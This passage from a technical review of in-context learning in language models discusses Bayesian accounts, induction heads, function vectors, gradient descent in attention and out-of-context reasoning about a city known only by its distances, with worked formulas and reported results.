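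The test also assumes that a model treats the order of the data as irrelevant. The experimenters knew the order was irrelevant because they had generated the flips independently. But a Bayesian predictor that allows for streaks or a swapped coin can also fail the test, and order matters in much of the text on the web. The results therefore refute one Bayesian account, in which the model treats the examples as interchangeable.

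### What does sensitivity to order cost?

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian, since rearranging the same examples changes their predictions. Their reply is that a departure matters only as far as it makes the predictions worse. If $b$ is the Bayesian prediction and $q^g$ is the model's prediction when the examples come in order $g$, then the average extra loss splits into two parts,

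$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q^g)=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,$$

where $\bar q$ is the average of the model's predictions over all the orders. $J$ is never negative, and it is the cost of having to read the examples in one arbitrary order. A model can therefore be sensitive to order and still predict almost as well as a Bayesian one, provided that both parts are small.

On random sequences of 256 symbols, Qwen2.5 models predicted the next symbol almost as well as a Bayesian predictor. With sequences of zeros and ones, the loss per symbol was 0.020 bits higher than the Bayesian predictor's for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits higher for the 14-billion-parameter model. For comparison, predicting a fair coin flip has a loss of 1 bit. With four possible symbols, the differences were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. Before scoring, the researchers gave equal odds a 1% weight in the predictions,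 which limits the penalty for a very confident mistake.

After 256 symbols, however, almost any sensible method gives the same answer as a Bayesian one, even simple counting, which predicts each symbol as often as it has occurred. Short sequences are therefore a better test. After one symbol, simple counting gives that symbol a probability of 1 and the other three zero, while a Bayesian predictor that starts with half a count for each symbol gives it 0.5 and the others about 0.17 each. Averaged over orders, the models' predictions were more than 3 bits closer to the Bayesian answer than to simple counting. They were about as close to a rule that starts with a full count for each symbol as to the half-count one, but both rules are Bayesian and differ only in their priors. After four symbols, the models were still 0.12 to 0.13 bits away from the Bayesian prediction, so they are not near-perfect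 with little data.

The match was also looser for noisy straight-line relationships. After 100 examples with one input variable, the 7-billion-parameter model's average prediction correlated almost perfectly with the Bayesian one (0.988), but encoding the next digit with the model's probabilities still took an extra 0.131 bits. With two input variables, it took an extra 0.318 bits.

Chlon and colleagues also tested part of the claim about mechanism. They could read the number of ones and the length of the sequence almost exactly from the network's internal activity. They then copied the activity carrying this information from one prompt into another with different counts. For sequences of zeros and ones, this moved the prediction 85–88% of the way towards the prediction for the first prompt, while copying random activity of the same size had no such effect. The network therefore uses the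 counts. But a Bayesian predictor of coin flips and a simple counting rule both need only these counts, so the experiment doesn't show that the network weighs possible coins against each other.

These results are compatible with those of Falck and colleagues. Chlon and colleagues measured the next prediction after real data, whereas the martingale test tracks predictions over data the model has generated. A small error at each step may hardly affect a single prediction but build up over a series of generated data, so it matters more to the drug company than to a user who wants one prediction.

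### Poor priors and short memories

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, by Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), examines where the errors on coin flips come from. With no flips in the prompt, every model they tested gave heads a higher probability than tails. When the prompt stated the coin's true bias, base models still gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80%, whatever the stated percentage. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the coin always landed the same way.

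Actual flips influenced the models much more than the description did. Three flips moved Llama 3.1's predictions noticeably closer to the right probabilities, but even 100 did not make them match. Model size made little difference among Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayesian updates and that most of their errors come from poor priors.

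Another of their experiments complicates that conclusion. In a sequence of 100 flips, the coin landed heads 75% of the time in the first half and 25% in the second. The ordinary Bayesian rule, which counts all flips equally, did not fit the models' predictions well. A rule that gradually forgets fitted much better. It keeps a running count $\alpha$ for heads and $\beta$ for tails, and after each flip it shrinks both by a factor $\gamma$ before adding the new result:

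$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + I(H),\qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + I(T),\qquad p(\text{heads})=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

Here $I(H)$ is 1 if the flip was heads and 0 otherwise, and $I(T)$ is defined the same way for tails. When $\gamma = 1$, nothing is forgotten.

The discount was severe for several models, although Gupta and colleagues call it slight. In the long run, the total weight of all past flips is $1/(1-\gamma)$. This equals about eight flips for the base version of Llama 3.1 ($\gamma = 0.88$), about two for its instruction-tuned version (0.47), and fewer than one and a half for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 (0.31). A predictor with such a short memory can adapt quickly when a coin's bias changes, but its estimate of the bias never becomes steady.

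Gupta and colleagues fitted $\gamma$ to each model's predictions afterwards, so the fit describes the models' behaviour but doesn't show that they have any belief about changing coins. The researchers say explicitly that they don't claim the models are Bayesian internally. Somebody could still attribute the forgetting to an unusual prior, because it would suit a task that might change, as would the extra weight on recent labels that Kossen and colleagues found. But the coin in this experiment changed only once in 100 flips.

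### Learning curves for functions

Most tasks in a prompt require relating an input to an output, so Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) replaced coins with random functions in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*. They drew the functions from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves. A setting called the kernel determines how smooth the curves are and over what distance their values stay similar. If the kernel is known, an exact formula gives the Bayesian prediction at any new point.

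Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters were given up to 49 noisy points from a function and predicted its value at another point. As the number of points grew, their average error generally approached that of the Gaussian-process learner. Their error stayed well below that of a method that copies the value of the nearest point, so the models were doing more than retrieving a number from the prompt. The two larger models performed about equally well, and both did better than the smallest.

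For some rapidly varying functions, the models beat the Gaussian-process learner after a few points. Akata and colleagues take this as a sign that the models fit complex functions instead of just recalling numbers from the prompt. But no method can beat an exact Bayesian predictor on average when the functions come from that predictor's own prior, so the result may be due to chance, or the Gaussian-process learner may not have been quite optimal. The experiment also scored single numbers rather than probabilities, and many good curve-fitting methods would approach the same error. The match therefore shows that the models learn functions efficiently, but it is weaker evidence that they do so in a Bayesian way.

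Akata and colleagues also tried to infer the models' priors by calculating which kernel made the models' predictions most probable. This analysis favoured kernels that produce very rough functions, even when the true function was smooth. But it also favoured rough kernels when they ran it on predictions from a smooth Gaussian process, because a rough kernel spreads its probability more widely. After a correction, the apparent preference for roughness disappeared in some cases, though a preference for functions that vary over short distances remained. Fine-tuning on smooth functions shifted the models' predictions towards smoothness, so whatever serves as their prior can be changed.

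### An exact test with small programs

Coin flips and smooth curves are narrow families of tasks. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, used a much broader family, made up of all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions for a tiny computer. The computer moves along a row of bits, flips them and repeats steps. A program of length $\ell$ gets a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra instruction halves its weight. Some tasks also give less weight to slow programs. Because the researchers ran every program, they could calculate the exact posterior for any prompt. A model might see several inputs and outputs of a hidden program and predict its output for a new input, or see an output bit by bit and predict what follows.

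The best models got 92% of the answers right, but their probabilities were far from the Bayesian ones. Ozelim and Zenil scored these probabilities on a scale where the exact posterior gets 1, a predictor that always gives equal odds to 0, 1 and the end of the output gets 0.5, and the worst possible predictor gets 0. Of the 46 models whose probabilities were available, 45 scored below 0.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 86% of the questions correctly but scored 0.33. The models also learned slowly, averaging 62% correct after eight examples, while the Bayesian predictor got 98% right after four.

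A model can reason well and still score low, because nobody told the models about the tiny computer or its prior. Someone who expects a puzzle written by a person will assign different probabilities from someone who expects a random program, and both may update perfectly. Ozelim and Zenil stress this limit. Their choice of tasks also affects the comparison. They left out very short outputs, so when the reference gave an output at least a 50% chance of ending, it ended only 20% of the time. The models' average estimate of 24% was closer. Disagreement about endings made up 89% of the distance in the bit-by-bit task. But when the researchers scored only the choice between 0 and 1, 69 of 80 test runs still did worse than giving each bit equal odds.

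Defenders of the Bayesian account can always reply that a model has a different prior, so Ozelim and Zenil calculated how different it would have to be. If a Bayesian predictor gives the true task a prior of $\pi$, its total loss on a sequence which that task fully determines can never exceed $\log_2(1/\pi)$ bits. In 86.7% of nearly 24,000 sequences, the models had already lost more than 10 bits. To lose that much, a Bayesian predictor would have to have given the true task a prior below 1 in 1,000. That isn't absurd when there are millions of possible programs, so the calculation doesn't refute the defence.

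A prior has a harder time explaining how the models' answers change as examples are added. The examples contain no errors, so each one can only eliminate programs that don't fit. Once all the remaining programs give the same answer, further examples cannot change it, whatever the prior. Before that point, a Bayesian predictor may briefly lose a correct answer if an example eliminates the programs that supported it. The reference lost one correct answer for every nine it gained, always within the first two examples, and it regained the correct answer each time. The models lost about one for every two they gained, and 24% of the tasks that a model had solved at some point ended in a wrong answer. Some of this may be noise, since copies of the same model often solved different tasks. But many of the errors suggest copying. After eight examples, 70% of wrong answers repeated an output from the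 prompt.

Kossen and colleagues found that when labels were flipped, the models' uncertainty stopped shrinking as examples were added. This is also hard to explain with a wrong prior, because if a model gives the flipped rule any prior probability, enough consistent examples should make it certain of that rule.

Post-training seems to be part of the explanation. The base version of the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 lost a correct answer 9 times, the instruction-tuned version 39 times and the reasoning version 54 times. A Qwen3 model showed the same trend. Falck and colleagues suggest instruction tuning as a reason GPT-3.5 did worse than the larger GPT-3 on coin flips. Gupta and colleagues found that instruction tuning was associated with faster forgetting in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, but slower forgetting in Mistral. The Bayesian account derives its prediction from pretraining on a mixture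 of texts, so it gives no reason to expect a model to stay Bayesian after it is trained further for something else.

### Tasks that were not in the mixture

Taken literally, Xie and colleagues' formula gives no weight to a task that never occurred in pretraining. Suppose a model has trained only on the rules $y = x$, $y = 2x$ and $y = 3x$, and the examples in a prompt follow $y = 2.4x$ with a little noise. As the examples accumulate, a Bayesian predictor limited to these rules will assign more and more probability to $y = 2x$, the nearest one, while a learner that allows any slope will settle near 2.4.

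In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained toy transformers on smaller and larger collections of linear relationships. With few training tasks, the networks behaved like a Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only those tasks. Beyond a certain number, they also solved new tasks, much as if their prior covered all linear relationships. The title calls this non-Bayesian because the network departs from the ideal predictor for the tasks it was trained on. The departure makes the network more useful because it brings it close to the ideal predictor for a broader set of tasks.

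*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains the change as a trade-off between fit and complexity. A learner that stores the list of training tasks fits the training data better, but a longer list takes more storage. As a rough illustration, suppose storing each task takes 20 bits, and knowing the list saves 0.01 bits on each of a million training sequences, or 10,000 bits in all. A list of 100 tasks takes only 2,000 bits, so it is worth storing, but a list of 10,000 tasks takes 200,000 bits, so the general rule is better. On this view, a departure from the ideal predictor may be the best a network can do with limited resources. This explanation is more testable than an appeal to unknown priors because it predicts when the network should switch.

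Compositional prompts, which Ujváry and colleagues examined in 2025, cause a related difficulty. If pretraining contained limericks and explanations of bookkeeping but no limericks about bookkeeping, the combined task has a prior of zero, and no number of examples can raise it. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might infer the parts of a task separately, such as its subject and its form. This makes the account more realistic, but it is incomplete without a description of which parts a model has learned and how it may combine them.

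*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) considers familiar tasks with unfamiliar instructions. In Indian English, "please revert with the numbers" asks for a reply, but a model trained on a lot of programming text may associate "revert" with undoing a change. If pretraining never paired the word with writing a reply, Bayes' rule gives the task of replying a probability of zero, however many examples of replies follow. The paper extends the rule so that an unfamiliar instruction counts against the right task by a finite amount instead of ruling it out.

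Under that extension, a single misleading instruction does limited harm. Suppose it makes a wrong task 1,000 times as likely as the right one, and each example favours the right task by a factor of 4. Five examples roughly cancel the instruction, and ten make the right task about 1,000 times as likely as the wrong one. Repeating the same instruction beside every example adds nothing, because the copies are not independent evidence. But if every example has its own misleading instruction, the harm can accumulate. If each instruction favours the wrong task by a factor of 5, it outweighs the example's factor of 4, and the wrong task becomes more likely with every example.

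Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how the extension treats instructions that never occurred with the task, which the pretraining text cannot determine. They prove that when one instruction governs the whole prompt, the extended predictor's error shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. For a real model, they must add a term for its distance from that predictor, and the model will converge on the right answer only if this distance also becomes small.

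## What does the network compute when it reads examples?

Bayes' rule can describe a model's predictions without describing how the network computes them. One proposal is that the network copies whatever followed similar text earlier in the prompt. Another is that it condenses the examples into a single vector, which triggers a procedure already stored in the weights. A third is that it fits a small model to the examples by gradient descent, while its own weights stay the same. These proposals may be compatible, since the evidence for them comes from different networks and tasks, and two of them sometimes describe the same arithmetic.

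All of them rely on attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. The network keeps a vector for each token and updates it in every layer. Each layer has one or more attention heads, and a head multiplies a token's vector by learned matrices to get three more vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to that point, turns the scores into weights with the softmax, and adds up the values in proportion:

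$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}\right)v_j,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. If there are only two positions and their scores are 3 and 0, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, and researchers would say that the head attends mainly to the position with the score of 3. Most transformers also have a feedforward network in each layer, which processes every position separately.

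### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains the token A followed by B, and A then occurs again, an induction head makes B more likely to come next. It does this with the help of another head in an earlier layer, a previous-token head, which adds to each position a record of the token just before it. Take the prompt "plim dax fep plim", and treat each invented word as one token:

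| Token | Record added by the previous-token head | Does it match the search from the last "plim"? |
|---|---|---|
| plim | none | no |
| dax | "plim" came before | yes |
| fep | "dax" came before | no |
| plim | "fep" came before | no |

At the last "plim", the induction head's query matches any key that records "plim" as the preceding token. The head attends to "dax", not to the earlier "plim", and copies "dax" into its output, which raises that token's score. A standard transformer needs at least two layers for this, because an earlier layer must write the record before the induction head can use it. The procedure works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training, so it differs from a lookup table of the training text.

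Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed about the same. A difference of 0.4 means the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the later position. Induction heads formed during the same period. Single-layer models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning.

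The two changes could have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would make other mechanisms possible. So they changed the architecture to let a head's keys include information from the previous token, which allows one layer to do what normally takes two. Single-layer models then showed the improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier than they had without the change.

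The most direct evidence comes from disabling heads in trained models. In small models without feedforward networks, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Disabling them also reduced in-context learning in small models with feedforward networks, but that result is harder to interpret because heads and feedforward networks interact. The researchers did not repeat the experiment on their largest models, so the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models is mainly correlational.

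Literal copying would not help much with a prompt of labelled examples, because the new input usually differs from all the earlier ones. However, some heads that copy random sequences also match by meaning. Olsson and colleagues gave a 13-billion-parameter model lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. One induction head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category, compared with the roughly 25% expected from a head that ignored the four equally common categories. This makes it plausible that induction heads contribute to learning from examples, though a few hand-picked heads cannot show how much.

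Research on toy transformers has also examined why the change is so sudden. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found that small networks went from high loss to almost perfect accuracy just as their induction heads formed. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, in *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), analysed only the previous-token part, in a one-layer network. With softmax attention, the loss dropped sharply once the training set reached about 300 sequences, and the head switched from attending to all positions equally to attending to the preceding one. Without softmax, the copying pattern developed gradually. The suddenness may therefore come partly from the form of attention, and need not mean that the network has discovered something like an idea.

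### From copying to weighted counts

A head that copies after a single match is a poor predictor when several continuations are possible. One occurrence of "the ferry sails" in a prompt is weak evidence that "sails" always follows "the ferry". Older language models dealt with this by counting short word sequences, called n-grams, and combining the counts for longer and shorter contexts. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) proves that an induction circuit can do something similar with the text of the prompt.

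In their construction, the circuit compares the last $k$ tokens with the $k$ tokens before every earlier position $s$. Let $n_s$ be the number of places where the two agree. If all places count equally, the probability of a next token $m$ is

$$p(m)=\frac{c/|V|+\sum_s e^{\beta n_s}\,\mathbf 1[x_s=m]}{c+\sum_s e^{\beta n_s}},$$

where $\mathbf 1[x_s=m]$ is 1 if the token at $s$ is $m$ and 0 otherwise, $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $\beta$ sets how much each agreement counts. The constant $c$ comes from a marker at the start of the sequence. Attention to that marker has the same effect as adding a small count to every token.

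Suppose $e^\beta=10$, $c=0$ and the current context is "the ferry". One earlier position has the same two words before it and contains "sails", so it gets a weight of 100. Three positions match only on "ferry" and contain "waits", for a total weight of 30. Another 20 match neither word and contain other tokens, for a total weight of 20. The formula gives "sails" a probability of 0.67, "waits" 0.20 and everything else 0.13. Counting only exact matches would give "sails" a probability of 1, and the formula approaches this method as $\beta$ grows.

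D'Angelo and colleagues report that transformers trained on random sequences with known statistics developed the predicted attention patterns. The transformers also matched or beat the classical counting methods tested in cases where this kind of smoothing should help. The copying account can therefore explain more than it first appears to, since an induction circuit can weigh partial matches instead of repeating one. But the training sequences came from artificial processes in which the next token depends only on the last few. A language model may need to use the meaning of a whole sentence, which the formula leaves out.

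### Function vectors

Two research groups found in 2023 that a vector taken from one prompt can make a model do that prompt's task in another prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues started with prompts that showed a task by example, such as giving the opposite of a word (*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, 2023). They recorded each attention head's contribution at the last token and averaged it over many prompts.

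To find the heads that mattered, they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent rule. They then replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 attention heads, they selected the ten heads with the largest average effect across many tasks. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of those heads' average outputs,

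$$v_t=\sum_{a\in\mathcal A}\bar a_t,$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the set of selected heads. The researchers then gave the model a new word with no examples, and added $v_t$ to the network's vector for the last token, about a third of the way through the layers.

The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation into French. It covers only questions that the models answered correctly when given ten proper examples.

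| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vector also worked in ordinary sentences, so its effect doesn't depend on the layout of the original examples. Given the prompt "When I think of the word [test word], it usually means", GPT-J produced an antonym 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

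Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) used a simpler method in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They gave a model examples of a task, followed by a word such as "plum" and an arrow. They then took the network's whole vector for that arrow at a middle layer and put it in place of the arrow's vector in a prompt that contained only a new, unrelated word and an arrow. Across 18 simple tasks and several open models, this kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models achieved with examples. With neither examples nor the vector, accuracy was only 10–20%.

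The researchers also inserted vectors that conflicted with the examples in the prompt. In one test, the examples showed how to give the next letter of the alphabet, while the vector came from a task of capitalising letters. The model followed the vector 77% of the time. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector came from a task of adding "-ing", the model followed the vector 95% of the time. In these cases the later layers seem to rely mainly on the vector, even though the examples are still in the prompt.

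Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector for antonyms triggers a procedure that the rest of the network carries out, rather than containing a list of antonyms. They base this partly on the finding that the vector loses most of its effect when added in late layers, where little of the network is left to act on it. This fits the view that examples identify a task the model can already do. But it is weak evidence against the learning view, because capitals, antonyms and translation are all tasks that would have appeared in pretraining. A better test would use an arbitrary code, such as "foo" for praise and "bar" for criticism, and check whether one vector can reproduce the pairing in a new prompt.

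How the network builds the vector is also poorly understood, according to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), which conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only tasks with one-token answers, and that a single vector may not be enough for harder tasks. Someone following a long set of exceptions, for instance, may need to go back to the examples themselves.

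### Which heads matter for few-shot accuracy?

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, while Todd and colleagues traced it to the heads that carry function vectors. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head for both behaviours and took the top 2% on each score. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the others they overlapped by 5–15%. But the two scores were correlated. The typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than at least 90% of all heads.

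That correlation can mislead an experimenter who disables induction heads, because some of those heads also carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore disabled induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, then did the reverse, testing the models on 19 language tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads lowered it substantially, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects.

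The result is compatible with what Olsson and colleagues measured. When Yin and Steinhardt used the difference in loss between early and late tokens as their measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank in larger models. A model can get better at predicting the 500th token of a novel because names and phrases recur, but that improvement has little to do with inferring a rule from ten examples. Much of the disagreement therefore came from using "in-context learning" for two different abilities.

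The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect. Yin and Steinhardt selected these heads by whether they helped a model answer prompts with examples, then tested whether removing them hurt performance on the same kind of prompt. They selected induction heads by attention patterns on random tokens. The final tests used different tasks from the selection, so the result is not circular, but function-vector heads still had the advantage of being chosen for their effect on similar tasks.

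Induction heads may still matter while a model is training. In the Pythia models they appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and accuracy on prompts with examples began to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually. Many of them had earlier behaved like induction heads, but no induction head developed from a function-vector head. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning to copy helps the model develop the more abstract mechanism. Testing this would require suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form.

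### One step of gradient descent

The third proposal treats the prompt as a small training set. Suppose it contains $N$ pairs of numbers, and the task is to predict $y$ from $x$ with a line through zero, $y=wx$. The error is

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(wx_i-y_i)^2,$$

and its slope is

$$\frac{dL}{dw}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(wx_i-y_i)\,x_i.$$

Gradient descent subtracts the slope, multiplied by a step size $\eta$, from the current weight. If $w$ starts at zero, the term $wx_i$ disappears, and after one step the weight and the prediction for a new input $x_q$ are

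$$w_1=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_ix_i,\qquad w_1x_q=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_ix_q).$$

Linear attention is attention without the softmax. It multiplies each value by the product of its key and the query, then adds up the results. If the keys are the $x_i$, the values are the $y_i$ and the query is $x_q$, the sum is $\sum_i y_i(x_ix_q)$. The head's output matrix can multiply this by $\eta/N$, which gives exactly the prediction above. The network outputs a fitted line's prediction without changing its own weights, which do not include $w$.

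Take the examples $x=1,\ y=2$ and $x=2,\ y=4$, with a step size of 0.4. Gradient descent gives

$$w_1=\frac{0.4}{2}(2\times1+4\times2)=2,$$

so the prediction at $x=3$ is 6. In the attention calculation, the products of the keys with the query are 3 and 6. The weighted sum of the values is $2\times3+4\times6=30$, and multiplying by 0.2 again gives 6. Softmax attention with the same keys, values and query would return 3.9, because it averages the values and an average of 2 and 4 cannot reach 6.

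The step size of 0.4 was convenient because it reaches the right weight in one step. With a step size of 0.1, the first step reaches only 0.5 and each later step removes a quarter of the remaining error, so the weight after ten steps is 1.89. A transformer can carry out later steps in later layers. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proves that one layer of linear attention can carry out a step for inputs and outputs of any dimension.

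They also discuss how induction heads could be a special case of gradient descent. Suppose each token is a vector with a 1 in the position assigned to that token and zeros elsewhere. Let $x_i$ be a token in the prompt and $y_i$ the token that follows it. The dot product of $x_i$ with the current token is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they differ, so adding up the $y_i$, each weighted by this product, counts which tokens followed earlier occurrences of the current one. One step of gradient descent does the same calculation in this case.

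### Do trained networks work this way?

Von Oswald and colleagues had proved that suitable weights exist, and they then tested whether training finds them. They trained a layer of linear attention on random linear problems, with ten examples per prompt and a new problem every time. The trained layer had the same loss as one gradient step with a well-chosen step size, and the two gave almost the same predictions. They also performed equally well on inputs of a different size from those in training. Blending the trained weights with those from the proof left the loss unchanged, which is good evidence that training had found essentially the same solution.

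Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent by also correcting for the shape of the error surface. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) describes a related proof that the best weights for a simplified one-layer network carry out a preconditioned gradient descent step. The network multiplies the gradient by a matrix suited to the typical inputs, so the step can be larger in some directions than in others. The training data therefore influence which learning procedure the network acquires.

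Trained transformers do not always learn to use gradient descent. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, prove that a transformer can implement a gradient step or an exact method called ridge regression, but note that it need not learn either. They trained a standard 16-layer transformer on problems with eight inputs and no noise. Some prompts had too few examples to determine the answer, so different methods would make different predictions. The network's predictions were much closer to those of ordinary least squares, which finds the best-fitting weights exactly, than to those of gradient descent run for one step or one pass through the examples. Networks of other depths matched other methods.

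None of these networks is a language model. Researchers trained them only on regression and gave them the numbers directly as vectors. The simplest proof puts each input and its answer in the same vector and omits the softmax. A language model receives text, and it isn't obvious what $w$, the error or the starting point would be in a prompt for antonyms. The construction proves that the architecture can perform gradient descent, much as the modular-addition network proves that it can perform trigonometry. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

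The question is still open for pretrained models. Hendel and colleagues cite a 2022 study that reported evidence of a connection between in-context learning and gradient descent in classification tasks. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) addresses the question, and *From Words to Numbers* (2024) cites it to support the view that the matter is still debated.

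One way to test the idea is to change the order of the examples. This should make no difference if the model takes the single step derived above, which adds up all the examples. Kossen and colleagues found that pretrained models favour whichever labelling rule came last, which rules out the single-step version for those prompts. But gradient descent can also take the examples one at a time, and later examples then tend to have more influence. So the claim that a model learns by gradient descent is testable only if it specifies the error, the starting point and the order of the steps. Otherwise its defenders can adjust these to fit the results, just as defenders of the Bayesian account can adjust the prior.

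### A prompt as a change of weights

There is a looser sense in which a prompt always acts like a change of weights. Suppose that without examples a layer receives the vector $a$ and multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$. Attention to the examples adds a vector $\delta$, so the layer receives $a+\delta$ instead. As long as $a$ is not zero, simple algebra gives

$$W(a+\delta)=\left(W+\frac{W\delta a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\right)a.$$

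The right-hand side is what the layer would compute without examples if its weights were slightly different. For example, if $W$, $a$ and $\delta$ are the single numbers 3, 2 and 1, the layer computes $3 \times (2 + 1) = 9$. A weight of 4.5 with the original input of 2 gives the same result, since $4.5 \times 2 = 9$.

The identity holds for any prompt, even nonsense, so it is not evidence that the network has learned anything from the examples. The equivalent change also depends on $a$, which depends on the question, so two questions after the same examples will generally correspond to different changes. Fine-tuning, by contrast, produces the same weights for every question. To support the claim that a model learns from its prompt by gradient descent, researchers would have to show that these changes reduce some error on the examples, which the algebra does not guarantee.

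### Where gradient descent and Bayes' rule agree

Gradient descent can lead to the Bayesian answer. Ridge regression is the clearest case. It minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights,

$$\sum_i(wx_i-y_i)^2+\lambda w^2,$$

and for a single input the solution is

$$w=\frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{\sum_i x_i^2+\lambda}.$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this is also the Bayesian estimate, the posterior mean, if the prior for $w$ and the noise in $y$ both follow bell curves. The penalty $\lambda$ is then the noise variance divided by the prior variance. With the two examples above and $\lambda=1$, the estimate is $10/(5+1)=1.67$, and the prediction at $x=3$ is 5 instead of 6. The prior makes weights near zero more likely, so it pulls the estimate toward zero.

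Repeated gradient steps on the penalised error approach the same number. In this example, a single step on the error without the penalty also reaches it if the step size is 1/3, which gives $w=\tfrac{1/3}{2}\times10=1.67$. The right step size depends on the inputs, so a network with a fixed step size would match the Bayesian estimate exactly on some prompts and only roughly on others. With several inputs, a single step would also need a suitable preconditioning matrix. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, claim a broader equivalence between adapting to a context and a form of ridge regression, but only for squared error, linear predictions and fixed features.

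Weighted counts can also agree with Bayes' rule. The formula of D'Angelo and colleagues becomes $(h+1)/(n+2)$ when there are no earlier words to match, there are two possible tokens, and $c=2$. This is the Bayesian prediction for a coin after $h$ heads in $n$ flips.

Akyürek and colleagues found that their widest and deepest networks approached Bayesian predictions. They also looked for traces of the calculation inside the networks. The activity in late layers encoded the fitted weights and one of the sums that standard methods use to calculate them. They call this evidence preliminary, and a network can contain information it doesn't use, as Lepori and colleagues found with the word grids. A stronger test would change the fitted weights encoded in that activity and check whether the network's prediction changes to match.

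## Can a model infer facts that no training document states?

When the evidence for a conclusion is in the prompt, the model can access all of it at once through attention. Evidence from training is harder to combine, because the model no longer has the documents, only the changes they made to its weights. Experiments on out-of-context reasoning, in which none of the evidence is in the prompt, count against two opposing folk theories. One is that a model learns only the facts its training documents state, and the other is that it infers every conclusion they support. Suppose a ferry timetable and a diary in the training data together establish the date a passenger reached her island, but no document states it. The model could never give that date under the first theory and always could under the second.

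### A city known only by its distances

Developers might try to keep a model from learning a dangerous fact by deleting every document that states it, but hints could remain in other documents. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can combine such hints, using a harmless fact. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, on statements about places with invented names, such as that "City 50337" is 16,900 km from Sydney. None of the documents identified City 50337 by its real name, Paris.

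One distance places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A distance from another city leaves two points where the circles cross, and a third distance normally settles which is right. If two places have latitudes $\varphi_1, \varphi_2$ and longitudes $\lambda_1, \lambda_2$, the distance $d$ between them on a globe of radius $R$ satisfies

$$\cos\frac{d}{R}=\sin\varphi_1\sin\varphi_2+\cos\varphi_1\cos\varphi_2\cos(\lambda_1-\lambda_2).$$

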